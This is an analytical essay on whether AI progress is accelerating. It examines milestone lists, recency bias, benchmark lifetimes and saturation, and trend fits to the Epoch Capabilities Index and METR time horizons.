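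The Laplace test would probably miss a slower acceleration. If the rate of steps doubled every ten years, the test would detect it in only about one six-step ladder in ten, not much more than the 5% of false alarms at a constant rate. Given the first and last steps, the early dates are 1.6 times as probable at a constant rate as at a rate that doubles every decade, and the late dates are 1.1 times as probable. This is very weak evidence against acceleration, and it should hardly change the mind of a reader who had good reasons to expect a doubling every decade.

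### What happens when recent steps are added

Reasoning models (September 2024) and computer use (October 2024) came 143 and 144 months after AlexNet. Adding them to the six-step ladder raises the Laplace score of both sets.

| Ladder | Early set | Late set |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps | −0.94 | −0.10 |
| With reasoning models | −0.55 | 0.11 |
| With reasoning models and computer use | 0.18 | 0.78 |

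Both scores are now positive, but neither is close to 1.645. Adding ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4o (May 2024), DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) and image generation in GPT-4o (March 2025) raises the scores to 1.88 and 2.33, both above 1.645. A reader who saw only the longer list might conclude that the acceleration was statistically confirmed.

The score depends on listing recent work in more detail than older work. R1, another reasoning model released four months after o1, has its own entry, while R-CNN, Fast R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, which appeared within about a year and a half, count together as one step. The early set's score would fall from 1.88 to 0.36 if the list covered the earlier years in similar detail by adding attention-based translation (September 2014), Xu's image-captioning model (February 2015), Faster R-CNN (June 2015), ResNet (December 2015), AlphaGo (March 2016) and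 GPT-3 (May 2020).

Both extended lists are hand-picked, so neither score measures the true pace. The scores do show that the choice of entries can produce a significant result or remove it. The Laplace test assumes that the list contains every event of a certain kind, or the same share of them from each period, and this cannot be checked from the dates alone.

### Recency selection

Recency selection is the tendency to list recent events in finer detail than distant ones. The January 2006 blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* gives the example of someone in 1600, who could have named as many momentous events from the previous century as a modern person could from the twentieth. A modern list maker might reduce the earlier century to "the Reformation" but list radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the internet separately.

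The post also explains how this habit can create a smooth curve. To fit a very long history on one page and still show recent events, a list maker may use a logarithmic timeline, on which 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago are equally far apart. Spreading entries evenly along that line means that each event is a fixed number of times as old as the next one:

tᵢ₊₁ / tᵢ = c

Here tᵢ is the age of an event, tᵢ₊₁ is the age of the event before it, and c is a constant. Subtracting gives the interval between them:

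tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (1 − 1/c) × tᵢ₊₁

If each event on a list is a fixed number of times older than the next, the interval between them is proportional to the age of the earlier event. If that number is 10, an event 10,000 years ago is followed by a gap of 9,000 years, one 1,000 years ago by a gap of 900, and one 100 years ago by a gap of 90. The intervals shrink towards the date the list was made, whatever that date is, even if important events have always occurred at the same rate.

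### The dispute over Kurzweil's milestones

The post was a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that technology continues an acceleration that began with the evolution of life. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in fundamental technical approach, doubles every decade. His charts plotted milestones from the early history of life to modern inventions, with each event's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell roughly along a straight line, with ever shorter intervals towards the present.

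Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves. He had collected lists of major events from several sources for his 2002 paper *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Modis acknowledged that the dates in such lists could be uncertain and that the choice of events could be biased by the compiler's knowledge and specialty. Physicists, for example, tended to choose more events from the early universe.

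In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing events to fit the curves he wanted to find. Lanier said a pessimist could use the same method to show that space exploration was winding down, with a list that ran from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the time. Recalling the social movements of his childhood, he added that the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s would have made a similar curve, heading for a climax around 1969.

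Lanier's second example is stronger evidence for recency selection. Its events cluster towards the late 1960s, when people would have drawn the curve, rather than towards 2000. If selection creates the pattern, lists made at different times should each show events clustering towards the date the list was made. If the acceleration is real, older events should be just as dense in later lists as in earlier ones.

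Other critics pointed to omissions. The blog post *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) asked why the chart had personal computers but no aircraft, nuclear weapons or spaceflight. These omissions show that the choice of milestones was arbitrary, but not that it exaggerated the acceleration, because all three are twentieth-century inventions and adding them would make the recent intervals even shorter. The same post mentions the steam engine of classical antiquity, which would fill a much earlier gap.

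Plotting the data with two logarithmic axes also makes a straight line easy to obtain. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that doubling or halving a value barely moves its point on such a chart. On an axis that covers nine orders of magnitude, doubling a value moves the point by about 3% of the axis. One of the lists, from the American Museum of Natural History, places the invention of writing 6,300 years ago, the pyramids 4,600 years ago and Columbus's voyage 508 years ago. The interval grows from 1,700 years to 4,092, but the chart shows this as only a small deviation from the line. The right-hand end of the line also has to be low, because the next event on the list can't lie in the future. An event that happened 100 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 100 years.

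Kurzweil answered the charge that he had selected his events by pointing out that lists by different authors agree. He plotted 15 lists, from sources that included the museum and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and all showed the same general pattern. This is a good answer to Lanier's suspicion, because Kurzweil could not have chosen the events on lists that other people had compiled, and an error in only one list would tend to have little effect on the overall pattern.

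Agreement among lists of milestones does not rule out recency bias, because all the compilers could share it. Suppose 40 equally important advances occur in each of four successive decades, and every compiler lists 5% of those from the first decade, 10% from the second, 20% from the third and 40% from the fourth. Each list then has 2, 4, 8 and 16 entries for the four decades, although the true rate never changed. Fifteen such lists would agree closely, and combining them would only make the false trend look more certain. Compilers also read many of the same histories, so their lists are less independent than their number suggests.

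Kurzweil himself wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that very recent experience dominates people's memories. He used this to explain why people overlook acceleration and expect the future to resemble the last few years. Recent experience plausibly dominates list makers' memories too, in which case their lists would share a bias toward overrepresenting recent events.

None of this proves that the long acceleration is an illusion. *A Cute Gimmick* accepts that technology has changed faster recently than it did thousands of years ago. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* also offers population growth as a real cause, since more people make more discoveries, but says that its author had not worked out how much of the pattern each explanation covers. A straight line fitted to Modis's data accounted for 70% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.7), which is as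 consistent with real acceleration as with selection.

Researchers who accept the pattern disagree about whether it will continue. Korotayev, who studies long-term trends in history, finds that simple mathematical functions describe the milestones well, but he expects the pace to slow in the long run instead of exploding as Kurzweil predicted. Modis also expects a slowdown. In an update to his 2002 paper, he reported that an exponential trend would have brought three more milestones by 2018, but he saw none.

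That count depends on the same kind of judgement as the original lists. The period he judged included AlexNet, AlphaGo and the transformer, which a historian of AI might well have counted. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) later treated AI as the latest of 14 milestones since humans mastered fire and rated it about as important as the internet.

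## How long benchmarks last before systems match people

A benchmark's lifetime is the time from its publication until a system reaches its human baseline, which most well-known benchmarks have. Lifetimes depend less on a historian's judgement than intervals between milestones do, because publication dates and published scores mark both ends. The best-known chart of accelerating AI progress plots benchmark lifetimes.

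### How the chart works

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) used the chart to criticise benchmarks by showing how quickly fixed tests become outdated. The paper introduced a website where people write new test questions that fool the best current models. Each benchmark in the chart has its own line, with the year on the horizontal axis and systems' scores on the vertical axis. The scores are rescaled so that every line starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches people.

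Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and three colleagues, gives the formula:

scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

Here X is a system's score, H is the human baseline, and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

For example, the starting point for ImageNet is the winner of the first contest, which had a top-5 accuracy of 71.8%. The usual human figure is 94.9%, so the gap is 23.1 points. AlexNet's 83.6% becomes (83.6 − 94.9)/23.1 = −0.49, about halfway to the human level. ResNet's 96.43% becomes +0.07.

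*Introducing Dynabench* (Meta AI, 2020) is the usual source for benchmark lifetimes. It gives about 18 years for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE (a collection of language tasks). These figures are rough. The six years for ImageNet start when the dataset was published in 2009, but less than five years passed between the first contest and the first published result below the human error rate, which came from a single annotator.

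The 2023 update added newer language benchmarks to the chart. Systems matched people on SuperGLUE even sooner than they had on GLUE, although its creators meant it to last longer. Researchers then built much harder tests and began to score models on few-shot prompts instead of fine-tuning them for each task. Contextual AI notes that these changes made the curves slightly less steep. Although this is the most recent change on the chart, its makers still concluded that systems match people on benchmarks much sooner than they used to.

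Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the data, which cover 12 benchmarks and end in 2023. The three oldest benchmarks, MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard (a set of recorded telephone calls), test image or speech recognition. The other nine date from 2016 or later and test language, mathematics or programming. Because the older and newer benchmarks test different abilities, the chart can't separate the effect of a benchmark's age from the effect of what it tests.

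Kiela's team also doubted that a model scoring 0 had human ability. Language models of the time scored above 90% on two standard tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50% on later rounds of a test that people had written to fool such models.

### Headroom and speed

Headroom is the distance between the best score at launch and the human baseline. If systems improve at a steady rate, a benchmark's lifetime is

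lifetime = headroom / points gained per year

A shorter lifetime can therefore come from faster progress or from a test that was nearly beaten when it came out.

| Headroom at launch | Points gained per year | Lifetime | Slope on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 2 years | 0.5 per year |
| 15 | 15 | 1 year | 1 per year |
| 30 | 30 | 1 year | 1 per year |

Halving the starting gap between systems and people has exactly the same effect on the line as doubling the speed of progress, because the formula rescales every starting gap to one unit. Readers can't recover the original gap from the chart.

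Designers influence a benchmark's headroom when they decide how hard to make it. Meta AI advises them to avoid tests so easy that they soon become outdated, or so hard that every system fails. If designers follow this advice more closely than they did in the 1990s, benchmark lifetimes will shrink even if progress does not speed up. A benchmark also starts with more headroom if its designers test only weak systems in the original paper, rather than the best one available.

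Speed probably mattered more for GLUE. Its creators wrote in 2018 that solving it was beyond the transfer learning methods of the day, so they did not expect systems to match people on it within a year. Kiela and colleagues credit progress in language processing to more computing power, attention, transformers and pre-trained language models. GLUE came out just as researchers were combining these. Its short life is good evidence that systems' language ability jumped around 2018, but a single jump doesn't show that progress keeps getting faster.

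*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many of them quickly approached saturation, and gains tended to come in unforeseen bursts. Accuracy on ImageNet grew, jumped with AlexNet in 2012, and eventually stagnated. A decade after AlexNet, the best system's first guess was right about 91% of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports that this accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

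When progress comes in bursts, a benchmark's lifetime is hard to interpret because it depends on whether the benchmark came out before or after a burst. Suppose scores rise by 2 points a year, except for a burst of 20 points in 2018. A test on which systems start 24 points below people would last about two or three years if it came out in 2017, but about twelve if it came out in 2019.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

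Systems initially scored close to zero on some recent tests, so a lack of room to improve can't explain how quickly scores rose. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The latest scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026.

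| Benchmark | Published | Best score at launch | GPT-6 Astra | Time since launch | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% | 14 months | Corrected set with 43 problems instead of 50 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% | Under 6 months | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | March 2026 | – | 99.9% | Under 6 months | Different software between model and game |

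The launch score for FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the latest score from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch corrected the test between the two scores, addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A faulty problem can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the errors probably explain only a small part of the 93-point rise. The 14 months measure the time to saturation, not the time systems took to match mathematicians, because the score only compares answers with an answer key.

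Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 and reported that people could solve all of its games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. How far Astra has closed that gap depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two of them:

- The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. It works the same way for every company's models.
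- The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. On the Provider Adapter harness, every setting scored at least 96.7%. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and Astra has not yet reached the benchmark's ceiling on that harness.

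Changing the harness can raise scores without any change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and compressed its history. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

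ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had offered another explanation for failures in the same game. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified what individual actions did but never combined these findings into a plan. This could be a limit of Opus 4.7, but the model could behave similarly if its earlier reasoning was lost between moves.

Constantin (2026) emphasises the software harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That is fair for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the harness alone does not explain why the best score on the provider-neutral leaderboard also rose from below 1% to 62.7% in under six months.

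FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose by about 80 points a year, whereas ImageNet accuracy rose by about 5 points a year between 2010 and 2015. How fast a score rises depends partly on how widely the test's problems vary in difficulty, so the ratio of 16 does not mean that progress was 16 times as fast. For example, AI capability might rise by 10 units a year on some underlying scale. The score on a test would then take five years to go from 0% to 100% if its problems ranged in difficulty from 10 to 60, but one year if they all lay between 50 and 60.

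### What counts as matching people

Human baselines vary, as the problems do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test tasks of the original ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every task. A system that scored 97.5% would have done better than one tester but worse than the other, and worse than the two combined.

ARC-AGI-2, the subject of a contest from March to November 2025, was tested on members of the public. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and at least two solved each task that the designers kept. This shows that people can solve every task, but not that any one person would score 100%.

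ARC-AGI-3 also compares how many actions AI systems and people take. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to solve the games. It now says that Astra has passed human parity on this measure, but does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

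How a test is scored can also determine whether models still have room to improve on it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, so by the usual scoring rule the test was almost saturated at release. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and on closely related questions.

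A high benchmark score does not guarantee good work outside the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them held the top places on Epoch's index of combined benchmark results.

### Benchmarks that are still standing

A benchmark's lifetime is known only after a system has beaten it, so a list of beaten benchmarks omits recent ones that were not beaten quickly. Statisticians call this omission truncation. When Meta AI published its figures in September 2020, the longest lifetime they could include was two years for a test from 2018 and 22 years for one from 1998.

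Truncation can create a trend out of nothing. Suppose researchers publish three benchmarks in each of 2010, 2014 and 2018. In each group, one benchmark lasts two years, one lasts six and one lasts ten, so lifetimes never change. Someone who draws a chart at the end of 2020 would find the following:

| Published | Beaten after | Still standing | Average lifetime of the beaten | Total years standing per benchmark beaten |
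|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2, 6 and 10 years | None | 6 years | 18/3 = 6 |
| 2014 | 2 and 6 years | One, after 6 years | 4 years | 14/2 = 7 |
| 2018 | 2 years | Two, after 2 years | 2 years | 6/1 = 6 |

The last column, which covers both beaten and unbeaten benchmarks, shows almost no change. The average lifetime of the beaten benchmarks alone falls from six years to four and then to two, which looks like a steady acceleration.

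This correction comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. An unbeaten benchmark is counted as lasting at least as long as its current age, which statisticians call a censored observation. If every benchmark has the same chance of being beaten each year, the average lifetime can be estimated by adding up the years that all benchmarks, beaten and unbeaten, have lasted so far and dividing by the number beaten.

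The Kaplan–Meier method does not need that assumption. For each age at which a benchmark falls, it calculates what share of the benchmarks followed to that age survive beyond it. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the chance of surviving beyond that age. In the example, two-thirds of each group survive beyond two years. At six years, two of the four benchmarks still under observation fall, so the chance of surviving beyond six years is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is also the true share.

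Truncation probably exaggerates the fall in benchmark lifetimes from 18 years to six to one, but lifetimes may still have shortened. Truncation removes long recent lifetimes but not short early ones, so if systems had matched people on many 1990s tests within a year, a complete list would include those tests. A famous chart might leave them out, because people tend to forget tests that were useful only briefly. The 2023 version of the chart reduces truncation a little by including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which models still trailed people.

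A proper survival analysis would need a complete list of benchmarks, including the obscure ones, but Ott and colleagues found that many benchmarks never come into wide use. A test can remain unbeaten for ten years because it is hard or because nobody tried it. Counting neglected tests as survivors would make lifetimes look too long, especially in years when researchers published many of them.

### A snapshot of 60 benchmarks

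Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, including some that systems had not beaten. They did not use human baselines, which are often missing or inconsistent. Their saturation index instead measures whether a benchmark can still distinguish the best model from the fifth best:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

index = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]² )

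Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores as fractions, n is the number of questions, and SE estimates how much the difference between the scores could vary by chance. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

Suppose a test has 2,500 questions and the two models score 93% and 90%. SE is about 0.056, the gap of 0.03 is 0.54 times that, and the index is 0.75. Akhtar's team count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more.

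The formula divides by the square root of n, whereas the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. The researchers chose this to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. Dividing by n instead lowers the index in the example from 0.75 to almost zero, because a three-point gap on 2,500 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers made this change for all their benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the finding that some are more saturated than others.

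The index can also be high when all the leading models do badly on a test. If five models all score 20%, the index is 1, even though they have plenty of room to improve. The researchers call this stagnation and distinguish it from saturation, but admit that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. A new method can end stagnation and make the benchmark useful again.

Older benchmarks were more often highly saturated (54.5% of those more than 60 months old, compared with 42.9% of those less than 24 months old), but the difference was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of many properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation, and benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

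The high share of young benchmarks that are already saturated may mean that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking. If every benchmark had a 50% chance of saturating in any two-year period, about 29% of one-year-old benchmarks and 82% of five-year-old ones would be saturated. The actual difference is much smaller, which is what would happen if recent benchmarks were saturating faster than older ones did.

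But the way the researchers chose their benchmarks could produce the same pattern. They required recent results for several models, and a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of those reports between 2022 and 2025. An old test that saturated in 2019 and dropped out of use would not qualify, so the old benchmarks in the sample are disproportionately those that lasted. New tests may also start with less room for scores to rise.

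The study records each benchmark's state at one time, not the date it became saturated. In its data, a five-year-old test that saturated after six months looks the same as one that saturated last week. To learn whether lifetimes are shrinking, researchers would have to record when each test could no longer separate the best models, and compare tests published in different years at the same age.

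## Trends on continuous measures of capability

A benchmark stops measuring progress once systems saturate it, so tracking progress over a long period requires either combining many tests or using tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, while METR's time horizon puts short and long tasks on one scale. Both give each model a number, so researchers don't have to decide which advances count as milestones, though they still have to choose the tests. Progress sped up on both measures in 2024, but the evidence that it has kept speeding up since then is much weaker.

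### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The raw material for the ECI is a table of models and their benchmark scores, with many gaps because few models take every test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that each score depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula,

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI;
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale;
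- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25%. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 59% and 39%. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

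The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that were never scored on the same test, as long as other models and tests connect them. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Those two settings don't establish whether a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

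The ECI also depends on which benchmarks go into it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. A single score also can't show what a model specialises in. Several of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

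### Time horizons

METR started with about 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. Ge and colleagues give the formula, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the model's chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, β the slope and h the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

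With a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes then has a 60/300 = 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 60/75 = 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, success would depend less on task length, and the 80% horizon would be under four minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can reliably do an hour of human work.

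Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no ceiling. On METR's original tasks, it grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to five minutes for GPT-4 and 2.3 hours for GPT-5, according to data that Epoch AI compiled. Researchers usually plot horizons on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant doubling time.

The two measures mostly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI notes that when the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. A constant yearly gain in ECI therefore describes much the same history as a constant doubling time.

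### Eight curves for four measures

The most thorough test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several benchmarks with a similar logistic formula;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

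The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two line segments | At most one change of pace |
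| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant ratio |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a single line means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

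A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers compared predictions. Their method, expanding-window cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the early data only, for example ECI scores up to June 2024.
2. Use the curve to predict the scores of later models, and measure the error over the following six months.
3. Add the next observation to the early data and repeat.

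The error is the root mean square of the differences between predicted and actual scores. If a curve predicts 140 and 141 for two models that score 143 and 145, it is off by 3 and 4 points, and the error is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.5. The team chose six months as the main forecasting period in advance, but also tested forecasts for the next release and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. To guard against this, the team prepared the data in four ways, one of which used a straight line to fill in values for the days between record-setting models. The main conclusions held in all four. The team also removed observations to see whether a different curve would fit best.

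The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 when compared with a single straight line. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was about two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

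Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. One possible reason is that developers have not trained their models to work within the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools. Another is that the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The study provides better evidence of when progress sped up than of why. Around the time that reasoning models appeared, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Comparing reasoning models with other models does not separate the effects of these changes.

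### Why one analysis says April and another September

Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with data from 1 September 2026. Among models that set a record for their type, reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, while other models gained 6 points a year since GPT-4. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates correspond to a doubling every four months for reasoning models and every ten months for other models.

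An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It found that scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which it summarised as 90% faster growth. The same method dated a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024.

The two dates for the ECI differ mainly because the earlier analysis required its two lines to meet, while the later one lets the line for reasoning models start higher. In December 2024, for instance, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model released six days earlier, scored 135.2. Two lines that must meet can only approximate such a jump if the steeper line begins before it.

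The later analysis shows how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024, its reasoning line is at 137.3 and its other line is at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The gap shrinks by about 7.8 points for each year further back, so the lines would cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, before any reasoning model had been released. The April date therefore may not correspond to any event in April.

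The date of the bend is also uncertain. The earlier analysis uses 17 record-setting models, and its 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When the researchers resampled the data, two lines scored better than one in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the scoring rule penalised extra parameters.

A bend of this kind can also appear by chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a similar method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found growth 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just below the researchers' threshold of two. The April 2026 study is stronger evidence because its curves were tested on scores they had not been fitted to.

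### One bend or continuing acceleration

"AI progress has accelerated" can mean that the pace rose once and then stayed constant, or that it is still rising. In both cases, progress is faster in 2026 than in 2023, but the forecasts differ. If the pace rose only once, the ECI will keep gaining 14 points a year, but if the pace is still rising, the annual gain will grow.

Only the period since the bend can tell them apart. GPT-5 divides the reasoning era, as measured by the September 2026 data, into two nearly equal parts:

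| Period | ECI at the start | ECI at the end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 14.9 |

The pace was almost identical in both parts, as expected if the trend bent only once. But Fable 5's score has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the rate in the second part could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 points a year. A moderate acceleration could easily fall within that range.

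Internal data from one company, Anthropic, suggest that acceleration is continuing. METR studied the data from August to October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that capabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

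In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, with no other change in the rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

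A company can also accelerate while the frontier does not. On the public ECI, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, and Fable 5 set a new record, so part of the gain was catching up. The ratio also depends heavily on Fable 5, and falls to 1.3 if the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier.

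### Doubling times by start year

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time of the 50% horizon depended strongly on the first year of data:

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later, but a single increase in the growth rate would produce the same pattern as continuing acceleration. In a hypothetical series that doubles every eight months until the end of 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time is 5.4 months from 2019, 3.8 months from 2023 and 3.0 months from 2024, because later starting years include less of the slow period. Acceleration is continuing only if the doubling time keeps falling within the years after the increase.

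In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it barely changes the trend. A shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem for measuring the trend.

### The limits of the task suite

Even the larger suite has relatively few tasks that the newest models fail, as METR acknowledged at its release. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. If a model completes almost every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than most tasks in the suite, so the curve fitted to estimate that length has little data near it.

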